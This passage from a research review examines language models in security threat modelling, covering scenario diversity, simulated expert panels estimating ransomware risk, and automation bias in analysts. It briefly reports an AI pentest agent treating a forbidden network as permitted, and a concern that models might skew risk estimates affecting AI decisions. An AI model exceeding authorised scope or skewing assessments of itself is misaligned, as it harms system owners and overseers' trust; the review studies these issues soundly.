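| Ordinary personas and short titles | 264 | 274 | 263 |

With all three models, combining ordinary personas with short titles covered more combinations than the 208 produced by 99 people. The personas made the sessions start further apart but increased fixation within each session, so adding short titles helped. The same procedure did not make people's ideas more diverse.

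These are large improvements, but the experiment measured variety, not quality. Extra combinations do little to help a security team if they describe threats that don't exist. The gain from adding short titles to personas was also smaller when the model wrote its ideas one at a time rather than all at once.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found that using 20 randomly generated student personas raised GPT-4o's diversity score from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the human score of 0.773. Short drafts followed by revision raised it only to 0.698. Stranger personas, such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud, did not increase diversity further. Their ideas differed more from the students' ideas but were similar to one another.

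Simply asking for originality is less reliable. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make its product ideas bolder, then bolder still, diversity fell to 0.575, and many of the revised products now included a scent.

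### Sending models to different places

A more direct remedy is to give each request a different part of the problem. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o find new solutions to problems that students had identified, which raised diversity to 0.739. Random design requirements, such as folding flat into an envelope, raised it to 0.735. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt made almost no difference, so the variation probably has to be relevant to the task.

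*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies this approach to risk scenarios. Its generator receives a risk and a scenario type from a prepared taxonomy, but no earlier scenarios, so that it does not produce minor variations on them. A separate stage checks for diversity. Because the taxonomy changes the request, it should prevent much of the repetition. The product experiment suggests that hiding earlier answers would be a mistake if every request were the same.

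STRIDE could serve the same purpose for the library. A team could ask separately for spoofing, tampering and repudiation threats to each part of the site, instead of asking for 20 threats and labelling them afterwards. In the example with ten types, two requests per type would cover all ten in 20 scenarios, provided the model could write a valid threat of every type. But this works only for types already on the list, and varied personas don't depend on a list, so it makes sense to use both methods.

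### Mixing model families

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled 25 ideas from each of four companies' models. The pool scored 0.763 for diversity, not significantly different from the students' score. They recommend pooling as an easy strategy, but the best of the four models scored 0.756 alone. Pooling therefore adds little variety beyond the best model, and mainly protects a team from choosing an unusually repetitive one.

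Using models from different companies may do even less to make errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models used as judges are about as correlated when they come from different companies as when they come from the same one.

Coverage also depends on how a team combines the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but voting discarded many correct ones. A team that wants coverage should therefore keep and check threats that only one model lists, though this takes longer than keeping only those the models agree on.

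Variety within one organisation doesn't guarantee variety across an industry. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that writes economic shocks for testing investments. The severity of a shock depended mostly on the prompt and had little connection to its story. If many institutions used similar prompts, their scenarios could have different stories but prepare them all for losses of similar size.

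## Can simulated experts judge how likely a scenario is?

A security team cannot prepare for every threat scenario on its list, so it needs some idea of how likely each one is. Data on past attacks are often too scarce for this, so organisations ask experts. Two recent studies instead asked simulated experts, which are language models told to answer as specialists. The models' estimates for the individual steps of an attack were mostly close to those of human experts, but their estimates of how many criminals would attack, and how often, varied widely from one model to another. Neither study compared its estimates with real attacks.

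### How Delphi and IDEA work

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
2. A facilitator removes the names and summarises the estimates and reasons, including those of the outliers.
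3. The experts read the summary and revise their estimates.
4. The group repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one. But the process is slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

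SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses a variant of Delphi called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then meet to discuss their estimates and reasons. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results. Because the experts talk to one another directly, unlike in classical Delphi, they are more likely to notice when they have understood a question differently.

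In the automated version, a language model plays each expert with a different persona and can also play the facilitator. People only have to write the questions and the briefing.

### How a scenario becomes a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk from a scenario by multiplying how often someone attempts the attack, the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and the harm it would do. The second of these is itself a product. If an attack has n steps and every step must succeed, then

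P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance that the second step succeeds if the first one has.

Suppose that stealing the college library's borrower records takes five steps, and that each has a 0.80 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then has a chance of only 0.33. Small errors in the estimates can also make a large difference:

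| Estimates for the five steps | Calculation | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.80⁵ | 0.33 |
| All 0.05 too low | 0.75⁵ | 0.24 |
| All 0.05 too high | 0.85⁵ | 0.44 |
| Three 0.05 too high, two 0.05 too low | 0.85³ × 0.75² | 0.35 |

Errors in different directions mostly cancel out, as they do with the ratings in an ACH matrix, but an expert who overrates attackers in general will probably err in the same direction at every step.

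Forgetting the condition in P(s₂ | s₁) can cause a larger error. For example, two steps might each work half the time only because half of all libraries have not installed the same software update. An intruder who succeeds at the first step will also succeed at the second, so the chance of both is 0.50. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.50 would give 0.25.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to ransomware in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In their scenario, a criminal group steals and encrypts a small company's data and demands payment. They first estimate the risk without AI. Nine steps could fail, with most likely success rates between 50% and 90%, and together these give a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Raising all nine rates by five percentage points would increase that chance to 11.7%, and lowering them all by five points would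 reduce it to 3.3%.

The researchers then assumed that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

This simple product ignores the uncertainty in each number, so the full calculation uses the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. Software picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses. Using only one expert's answers in each round preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism.

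A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, argued that it would be better to ask cybersecurity experts directly how much damage to expect than to have them estimate each step. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and if companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences. Simply multiplying the estimates for each step leaves out both effects. It can also hide disagreement, because experts might agree about every step and still reject the formula that combines them.

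SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question improved the answers. They conceded that multiplying the answers might undo this benefit. They would like to try asking the question both whole and in parts, but have not had the time or the money to pay experts. A researcher could at least put both versions to a simulated panel, which would show whether the panel's answers are consistent, though not whether they are right.

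The choice of factors is also a matter of judgement. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for example, divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage.

### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI published its ransomware comparison in December 2025. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers asked these nine how ten factors in the scenario would change if the criminals had AI at each of five levels of ability. A task from a cybersecurity test defined each level, and the experts had to assume that the AI could solve that task and all easier ones. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The study of this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

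SaferAI had nine scenarios, so it also tried a simulated panel. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. The panel therefore involved no discussion and was closer to a poll than to a Delphi study.

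For probabilities, such as the chance that the criminals get into the network, the simulated panel's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated panel's estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If two quantities are both 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated panel's.

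The close agreement on probabilities is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because both panels started from the same estimates of the probabilities without AI. A probability that starts at 70% also has little room to rise. For AI of late 2025, the simulated panel's most likely values were only 2 to 11 percentage points above the starting estimates. A program that copied those estimates might also have come fairly close to the human experts, so it would be a useful comparison. Even a 6% error can matter. The panels estimated probabilities for five of the nine steps, and if all five were 6% too low, the estimated chance of a successful attack would be 27% too low.

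The personas may partly explain the low quantities. The network defender's description included "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer's description stressed how well security controls work. A panel with two such members could easily expect fewer attacks. In earlier experiments, the researchers had also noticed that simulated experts tended to agree with the more cautious human experts.

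The simulated panel's answers varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues accept that the personas may have been too similar. As the imagined AI grew more capable, the human experts also became much less certain about extreme losses, but the simulated panel did not. The experts' growing uncertainty makes sense because nobody has yet seen what such AI would do.

The simulated panel sometimes assigned less risk to a more capable AI. This is a contradiction, because the prompt said that the AI could solve the hardest task mentioned and all easier ones. The model may have been responding to how relevant a task seemed to the attack, and an easier task can be more relevant than a harder one. The researchers' ranking of the tasks may also have been wrong. The comparison with human experts wasn't quite fair, since they saw all the tasks at once and could easily make their answers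 rise with task difficulty. Showing the model the full list would be an easy way to test whether this explains the difference.

The human experts were an imperfect standard. One apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure only a third as large, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of ability. A gap between the two panels therefore doesn't show which was wrong.

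SaferAI used only simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI in its other eight scenarios, and had one cybersecurity expert check the answers for implausible values. If the model underestimates quantities in general, those eight results are probably too low. The researchers advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures.

### The same scenario with other models

Lorenz and Fritz ran a fuller version of the procedure, with two rounds and a language model as the facilitator. They tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two 2025 models that have since been superseded, on the same ransomware scenario. Each panel took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1.

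Lorenz and Fritz's paper is not an independent check of SaferAI's result. They compared their panels with the same nine human experts and adapted SaferAI's personas, and Fritz is an author of both studies. Readers could easily miss the connection because the paper cites the SaferAI study as "Barrett et al. (2025)". The paper does add evidence about different models and a more complete procedure.

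Here too, the simulated panels were close to the human experts on probabilities. The quantities were another matter. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI, and the last row multiplies the two above it:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
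| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

SaferAI's simulated panel was more cautious than the human experts, but Opus 4.1's estimates implied about 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' did. Caution therefore seems to depend on the model and prompt. An organisation that used only one model could get a figure 19 times as high as another organisation's, with no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

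The written reasons do not help to choose between the two. The same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, appeared about equally often in both models' reasons, but the models produced very different numbers from them.

The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of persona. Before any feedback, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4. A panel that runs on one model can therefore end up agreeing almost perfectly even though another model would give a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the gap between models. This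 is sensible, but a small gap between models can also be misleading, since 241 models gave very similar answers about existential risk without being independent.

Human panels can disagree with each other even more. In an earlier SaferAI study, from March 2025, two panels of experts estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware. The panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from the more pessimistic panel by only 5.0. Matching a single human panel is a weak test because the result depends on which panel the researchers recruit.

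### A question with two meanings

The ransomware comparison also revealed a fault in one of the questions. The experts' information sheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. One could answer with $550,000, or include the victims who pay nothing and answer with

0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

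The human experts started from the first figure, but four of the five personas in each simulated panel started from the second, which made the personas' estimates look far too low. The personas' reading was arguably more literal. The mistake could cause a serious error in a risk model, because applying the 30% payment rate a second time would reduce the average ransom to about $50,000.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question to cover only victims who pay and ran it again. Every persona now started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

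The facilitator's summary had made the original problem worse. In the first round, one Opus 4.1 persona had interpreted the question as the human experts did and estimated $575,000. After reading in the summary that one expert's estimate was well above the rest, the persona lowered its own to $275,000. Delphi feedback can correct an outlier, but it can also eliminate a minority view that deserves attention. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably answering a different question.

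Rewording the question closed only the gap in ransom size and did not explain why Opus 4.1 expected so many attackers. The wording probably does not explain the low quantities in SaferAI's study either. SaferAI's simulated panel gave a most likely ransom of about $627,000 for AI of late 2025, so it seems to have mostly interpreted the question as the human experts did.

Lorenz and Fritz had a reason to look for a fault in this question because the answers disagreed. Where the panels agreed, the researchers could have missed a misunderstanding that happened to produce similar numbers. Still, being able to inspect and repeat a study is an advantage, since few organisations could afford to bring back nine experts because of one badly worded question. In a separate test on sea-level rise, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28% when the researchers added ice-sheet measurements made after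 the original expert study.

### Why good predictions of test scores are not enough

Nobody knows the true number of future ransomware attacks, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on known figures, the published success rates of AI agents on three collections of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the others, and asked it to estimate the missing figure.

The panels' estimates were close to the actual success rates. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between the two was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents would have produced errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory does not seem to explain this accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to recall the scores from one of the collections without any other information, the errors were about three to four times as large.

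The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. Depending on the model and the collection, the true value fell inside the panel members' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases. Treating the top of a range as the worst case would often have been wrong.

These results show that the panels can use evidence, but the task was much easier than estimating the risk of an attack. The panel was given the results of similar agents, and most of its success depended on being told which agents they were. On one of the collections, the correlation was 0.97 with full descriptions and −0.22 without the names of the agents and the test. A model with information about which AI agents are stronger can place an agent between its neighbours in a table of results, but it has no comparable table for a kind of attack that has never happened. Even in this easier task, the largest error on one collection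 occurred when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the results it was given.

A test score also measures only what an AI system can do. Whether someone carries out an attack depends on motives, money, the risk of arrest and the victim's defences. A panel could predict every score correctly without knowing anything about these factors.

Rare events pose a further problem, because even the outcome may provide little information. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. If we treat each year as independent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is

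0.997¹⁰ = 0.97 in the first case, and 0.985¹⁰ = 0.86 in the second.

Ten years without such an event would therefore be consistent with both estimates, although one is five times the other. Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to check. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) expected AI to gain certain abilities no earlier than 2030, but later research indicated that it already had some of them.

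Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their tests are not conclusive. They treat accuracy on known quantities as necessary for estimating risks, but a panel that passes might still get the risks wrong. This reasonable position supports using simulated experts to produce estimates for examination, but gives little support to relying on a particular figure for annual losses.

### Hopes and doubts at a 2026 workshop

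*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Some were uneasy about simulated experts because the approach is new and has little evidence behind it. But there was also strong interest in finding out whether it could work, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, and consulting them is expensive. This interest is not surprising, since several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI.

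One of the paper's main concerns is circularity, because a language model that estimates the danger from language models shares the design of what it is assessing. A future model might also skew its answers if it detects that they will affect decisions about AI. Neither ransomware study tested for this, although Allen and Peterson's method of changing only the hints in a prompt would be a simple way to do so.

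Policymakers may also trust a human expert more than a simulated one, even if the simulated expert forecasts just as well. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two, with people overseeing the model's estimates. The cheapest version would be to have a simulated panel answer every question first and ask human experts only about those on which the models disagree, such as the number of attackers. But the experts would then never see questions on which all the models make the same mistake, so they should also answer a random sample of the rest.

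Better estimators would not fix a poor risk model. According to the workshop paper, most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others. Modelling these links is difficult because each pair of factors would need its own estimate, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

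Some decisions do not require an accurate estimate of total losses. Two risk models can give very different estimates of annual losses and still rank three defences in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the ranking may matter more than the exact figures. The college library may only need to know whether better passwords or better backups would prevent more harm. Nobody has yet tested whether simulated experts rank defences more reliably than they estimate losses.

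## Do machine suggestions narrow analysts' thinking?

Machine suggestions can narrow analysts' thinking, but how people work with a model seems to matter a great deal. In the experiment closest to real security work, testers with a language model found almost three times as many flaws as testers without one, but nearly all of those who got deep into the network entered it the same way. In experiments on stories and product ideas, individual results similarly improved while the group's results became more alike.

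### Anchoring, fixation and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion or number on later judgements. Fixation limits the kinds of ideas that people go on to have. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it. All of these bring analysts closer to the machine's answer, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose that the college library's staff begin a threat workshop by reading a list from a language model:

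| Effect | What happens in the workshop | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The model puts the chance of a stolen password at 30% a year. The staff argue about whether it is 20% or 40%, although on their own they would have said 5%. | Give groups different starting numbers |
| Fixation | Every threat on the list involves an outsider. The staff add six more outsiders and never discuss librarians. | Count the types of threat that people add with and without the list |
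| Automation bias | The list says the site keeps no record of new accounts. The staff copy this into the threat model, although the site does keep one. | Plant false threats in the list and leave out real ones |

The problems also need different remedies. If the staff wrote down their own estimate first, they might be less anchored, but they could still overlook librarians. Checking every entry against the site would catch the false claim about records but leave the list too narrow.

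Automation bias can also cause people to miss things. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook problems the machine did not flag. Omissions are probably the greater danger with a threat list, because the list can leave out the most important threat even when every entry is correct.

Studies in other fields give a rough idea of how often people follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, in a military identification exercise, cadets at the US Military Academy accepted an AI system's wrong answer to an easy question 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studied anchoring and automation bias separately, medical experts judged tissue samples alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments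 (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

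The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's suggestions when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting suggestions also takes extra effort in a threat workshop, because staff can accept an entry by leaving it in the table but may have to read the site's code to reject it.

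### Sorting real threats from bogus ones

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) presents the design of an experiment on how people decide whether a listed threat is real. The paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's method before the main data collection. It also describes a pilot with 41 master's students.

Each student considered two common tasks in software development, and received five realistic and five bogus threats for each. Some students could consult GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, some had a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. The last column adds the real threats that students accepted to the bogus ones they rejected:

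| Material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct decisions, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model accepted more threats, both real and bogus. Among students without a diagram, those with the model accepted on average 2.0 more real threats and 1.6 more bogus ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Students with both the model and the diagram did little better than random guessing, which would average 10 correct decisions. That last result could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about ten students.

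A security team might still want the model's help, because missing a real threat can be worse than investigating a bogus one. But the students seem to have overrated it. Of the 21 students who used the model, 14 agreed that it was useful for one of the two tasks, and 10 agreed that it was useful for the other.

Mbaka and Tuma report that all 21 students took the first advice the model gave them. This looks like strong automation bias, but ten of the students were new to security and only two had practical experience. The researchers also recorded conversations only for threats a student marked as realistic, so they could have missed cases where students rejected a threat against the model's advice.

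The completed experiment was less favourable to the model. Mbaka (2025) summarised it in a conference talk, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, under the heading "Less is more". People given some extra material did no better than people given none, and adding more material brought no further improvement. The talk gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the model again led people to accept more bogus threats. It also lists the use of students in most of Mbaka's research as a limitation.

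Extra material may do little to help people tell real threats from fabricated ones, whether or not it comes from a machine. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students were given a mixture of both. A data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told them apart when they already had another kind of diagram.

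These experiments test whether people accept what is on a list, so they are useful for studying automation bias. They can't detect fixation, because participants didn't have to think of threats themselves.

### Forty penetration testers

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 of them and paired those with similar experience. In each pair, one tester chosen at random could use an AI agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model from 2026. Each tester had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network.

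| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings per tester | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median | 14 | 2 |
| Average findings of high or critical severity | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Average number of machines or services with a finding | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Different findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that only this group made | 58 | 16 |

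In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had more findings and a higher severity score. This is good evidence that a model can widen what a typical tester finds. However, a tester working without the model had the highest individual score, 158 points, compared with a maximum of 135 among those who used it.

The unaided testers made 16 findings that nobody in the group using the model made, and 11 of these were of high or critical severity. A company that relied only on testers with this model could have missed all 16.

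Testers who used the model also showed signs of convergence. Of the 13 who reached the internal network with its help, 12 entered through the same application. Two of the three unaided testers who got in used a different route. Nobody using the model succeeded on that route, and only one person tried it, after explicitly telling the model to. The application may have been the easiest way in, and three unaided testers are too few to show what most people would have chosen. But all 20 testers with AI help used the same model, so one would expect their work to have become more alike.

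The totals also suggest narrowing, but they are harder to interpret. The group with the model made 306 valid findings, of which 104 were distinct, so on average about three people made each one. The unaided group made 112 findings, of which 62 were distinct, an average of fewer than two people for each. Any group that makes more findings will repeat itself more, so this does not prove that the model narrowed the search. A fairer comparison would draw 112 of the first group's findings at random and count how many were distinct.

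Two testers' experiences show how an error of omission can happen. In both cases, the model concluded that it had no promising options left. One tester accepted this and stopped trying to get further into the network. The other asked for a broader search, and the model then found a way in.

Human direction could also counteract the model's tendency to stick with one target. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent without a tester, it made 22 valid findings, more than the average for either group of people. But it stayed on one application and never reached the internal network. The testers intervened 1,131 times, and about a third of these interventions were followed by a change of direction or an additional line of attack.

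Testers with the model also gave experts more findings to check, and experts rejected a larger share of them (105 of 411, or 26%, compared with 27 of 139, or 19%, from testers without the model). Fifteen testers with the model went outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with two without it. In one case, the model listed a forbidden network among its suggestions, the tester selected it, and the model treated the choice as permission.

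### Better stories that are more alike

Research on creative work has examined convergence more directly. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories, some after seeing plot ideas from GPT-4. Raters judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports that similarity scores were 10.7% higher when writers had access to one idea and 8.9% higher with five.

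This trade-off is worse for a security team than for a reader. A person who reads one story loses nothing if someone else has written a similar one, but a manager who asks five analysts for threats wants them to find different ones.

AI images seem to cause fixation too. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on visual design by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues. People who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and they often copied elements of the AI images. The Google users could look at examples too, which suggests that looking at examples was not the whole problem.

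Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's stories converged because the writers had all received similar ideas. To test this, they used GPT-4o to create plots in the style of ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity was 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. Thirty plots made with Doshi and Hauser's original prompt averaged 91.0.

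People who then wrote stories with the varied plots produced a collection as diverse as that of people who had no AI help. There was some evidence that it was even more diverse when each writer saw only one plot. This is hopeful because it indicates that much of the problem comes from giving everyone the same suggestions.

The personas may not fully explain why the plots were varied. The plots in each persona's style came from one long list, while the comparison plots came from 30 separate requests to an older model. Separate requests made GPT-4o's product ideas more repetitive, so they could explain part of the difference in variety here.

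Whether a model narrows people's ideas also depends on how much of the writing it does. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for the sensors in cars. Some worked alone, while others refined their idea using a model's rewrites, suggestions, questions or default responses. Experts from the car industry rated the results. Rewriting improved the quality of the ideas but made them less diverse and left people feeling that the ideas were less their own. Suggestions and questions also improved quality, but suggestions did not reduce diversity and questions increased it. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these findings.

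Questions could suit threat modelling well. A model might generate questions for the library's staff, such as who can create an account and how anyone would notice a false one, and the staff would then write the threats. Izar Tarandach, a threat-modelling practitioner quoted on Shostack + Friends Blog, recommends a similar back-and-forth and warns against letting a model "file threats on autopilot". Neither his warning nor the car-sensor experiment shows that questions help people find more real threats, but this would be fairly easy to test.

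### Can AI loosen fixation?

Some studies have found that AI broadens people's ideas. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaer and colleagues in which undergraduates on a design course used language models in group brainwriting, where people write down ideas and build on one another's. The students produced more ideas and considered a wider range of solutions. Another 2024 study, by Habib and colleagues, found that ChatGPT improved divergent thinking, which means producing many ideas from one starting point. But the improvement was mainly in the number of ideas and their detail, so it is weaker evidence that people escaped a familiar line of thought.

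Timing might explain part of the conflict with the Midjourney experiment. In brainwriting, people usually write some ideas before they read anyone else's, so the students may have had several ideas of their own before they turned to the model. Someone who starts from a finished image has fewer ideas of their own to compare it with.

A study of advertising copy is consistent with this. Wan and Kalman report that Chen and Chan (2024) had people use a model either to ghostwrite adverts or to review adverts they had written themselves. The adverts became 60% more similar with the ghostwriter and 32% more similar with the reviewer. Writing first seems to have roughly halved the convergence, but it did not prevent it.

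Timing cannot fully explain the narrowing. In the car-sensor experiment, everyone who used a model already had an idea to refine, and diversity still fell when the model rewrote it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made a judgement before they saw the AI advice, and some still abandoned correct answers.

A better explanation for much of the conflict is that the studies measured different things. Shaer and colleagues looked at the range of solutions that students considered, while Doshi and Hauser looked at how similar different people's stories were. Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that four librarians list threats to the library's website, first alone and then with the same list from a model. The numbers are invented:

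| | Alone | With the same machine list |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per person | 5 | 8 |
| Threats that all four list | 2 | 7 |
| Threats that only that person lists | 3 | 1 |
| Different threats in total | 2 + (4 × 3) = 14 | 7 + (4 × 1) = 11 |

Each librarian's list is longer and may well cover more types of threat, but three threats no longer appear on anyone's list. Researchers would conclude that the model broadened the librarians' thinking if they studied individuals, but narrowed it if they studied the team.

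*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) proposes that AI can bring new ideas within a person's reach while displacing ideas the person was already developing. The paper reports no experiment, but its theory suggests that researchers should record what people are thinking before showing them the model's suggestions, because a count of the final ideas cannot show which ones were dropped.

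### Who should write first?

A team could divide the work in at least three ways, and researchers have tested only one of them on anything close to threat analysis:

| Workflow | What the library's staff would do | Evidence from security work |
|---|---|---|
| People first | Write their own threats, then read the model's list | Some practitioners choose it, but there is no test of the results |
| Machine first | Start from the model's list, then correct and extend it | The penetration-testing study comes close |
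| Separate lists | Work without seeing the model's list, then have someone merge the two | No direct test |

The case for having analysts think before they see a machine's suggestions comes mostly from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. In *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool that helps practitioners find privacy risks in AI products, one participant wrote down some ideas before reading the model's, "just making sure that doesn't create bias in my head". Another paused to check that the most important risks were already on the list. A third warned that less experienced people might simply accept the suggestions. The precautions are sensible, but the comments do not show whether participants found more risks as a result.

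Having analysts write their own ideas before seeing the machine's suggestions also has drawbacks. It takes longer, and people can become as attached to their own ideas as to a machine's. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of cybersecurity tasks, some participants abandoned correct answers when the model gave wrong ones in confident language, while others ignored correct advice, often because it was unclear or tentative. Writing first might make analysts less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to ignore correct advice.

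All 20 penetration testers with AI help began by giving the model the whole task, which is something like a machine-first workflow. They found much more than the unaided testers, and anyone arguing against starting with the machine has to account for that benefit. But Yu and colleagues compared this workflow only with having no model, so we don't know whether the same testers would have done better by spending the first hour alone. The human-plus-AI condition in the Futures Wheel study also produced longer lists, though the risks were less specific for two of the three products.

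Starting with a model could also affect people's later work. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, participants who began with the model did better on later tasks without it. But Maier and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a model's ideas made people worse at producing ideas on their own afterwards. These results may not conflict, because learning to recognise an attack is different from inventing something new.

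Separate lists should protect best against fixation, since neither can influence the other. The penetration-testing results give a rough idea of the benefit. The two groups together produced 120 different findings, compared with 104 from the group with the model. But combining the groups also doubles the number of testers from 20 to 40. Another 20 testers with the model might have added as many findings, or they might have mostly repeated what the first 20 found.

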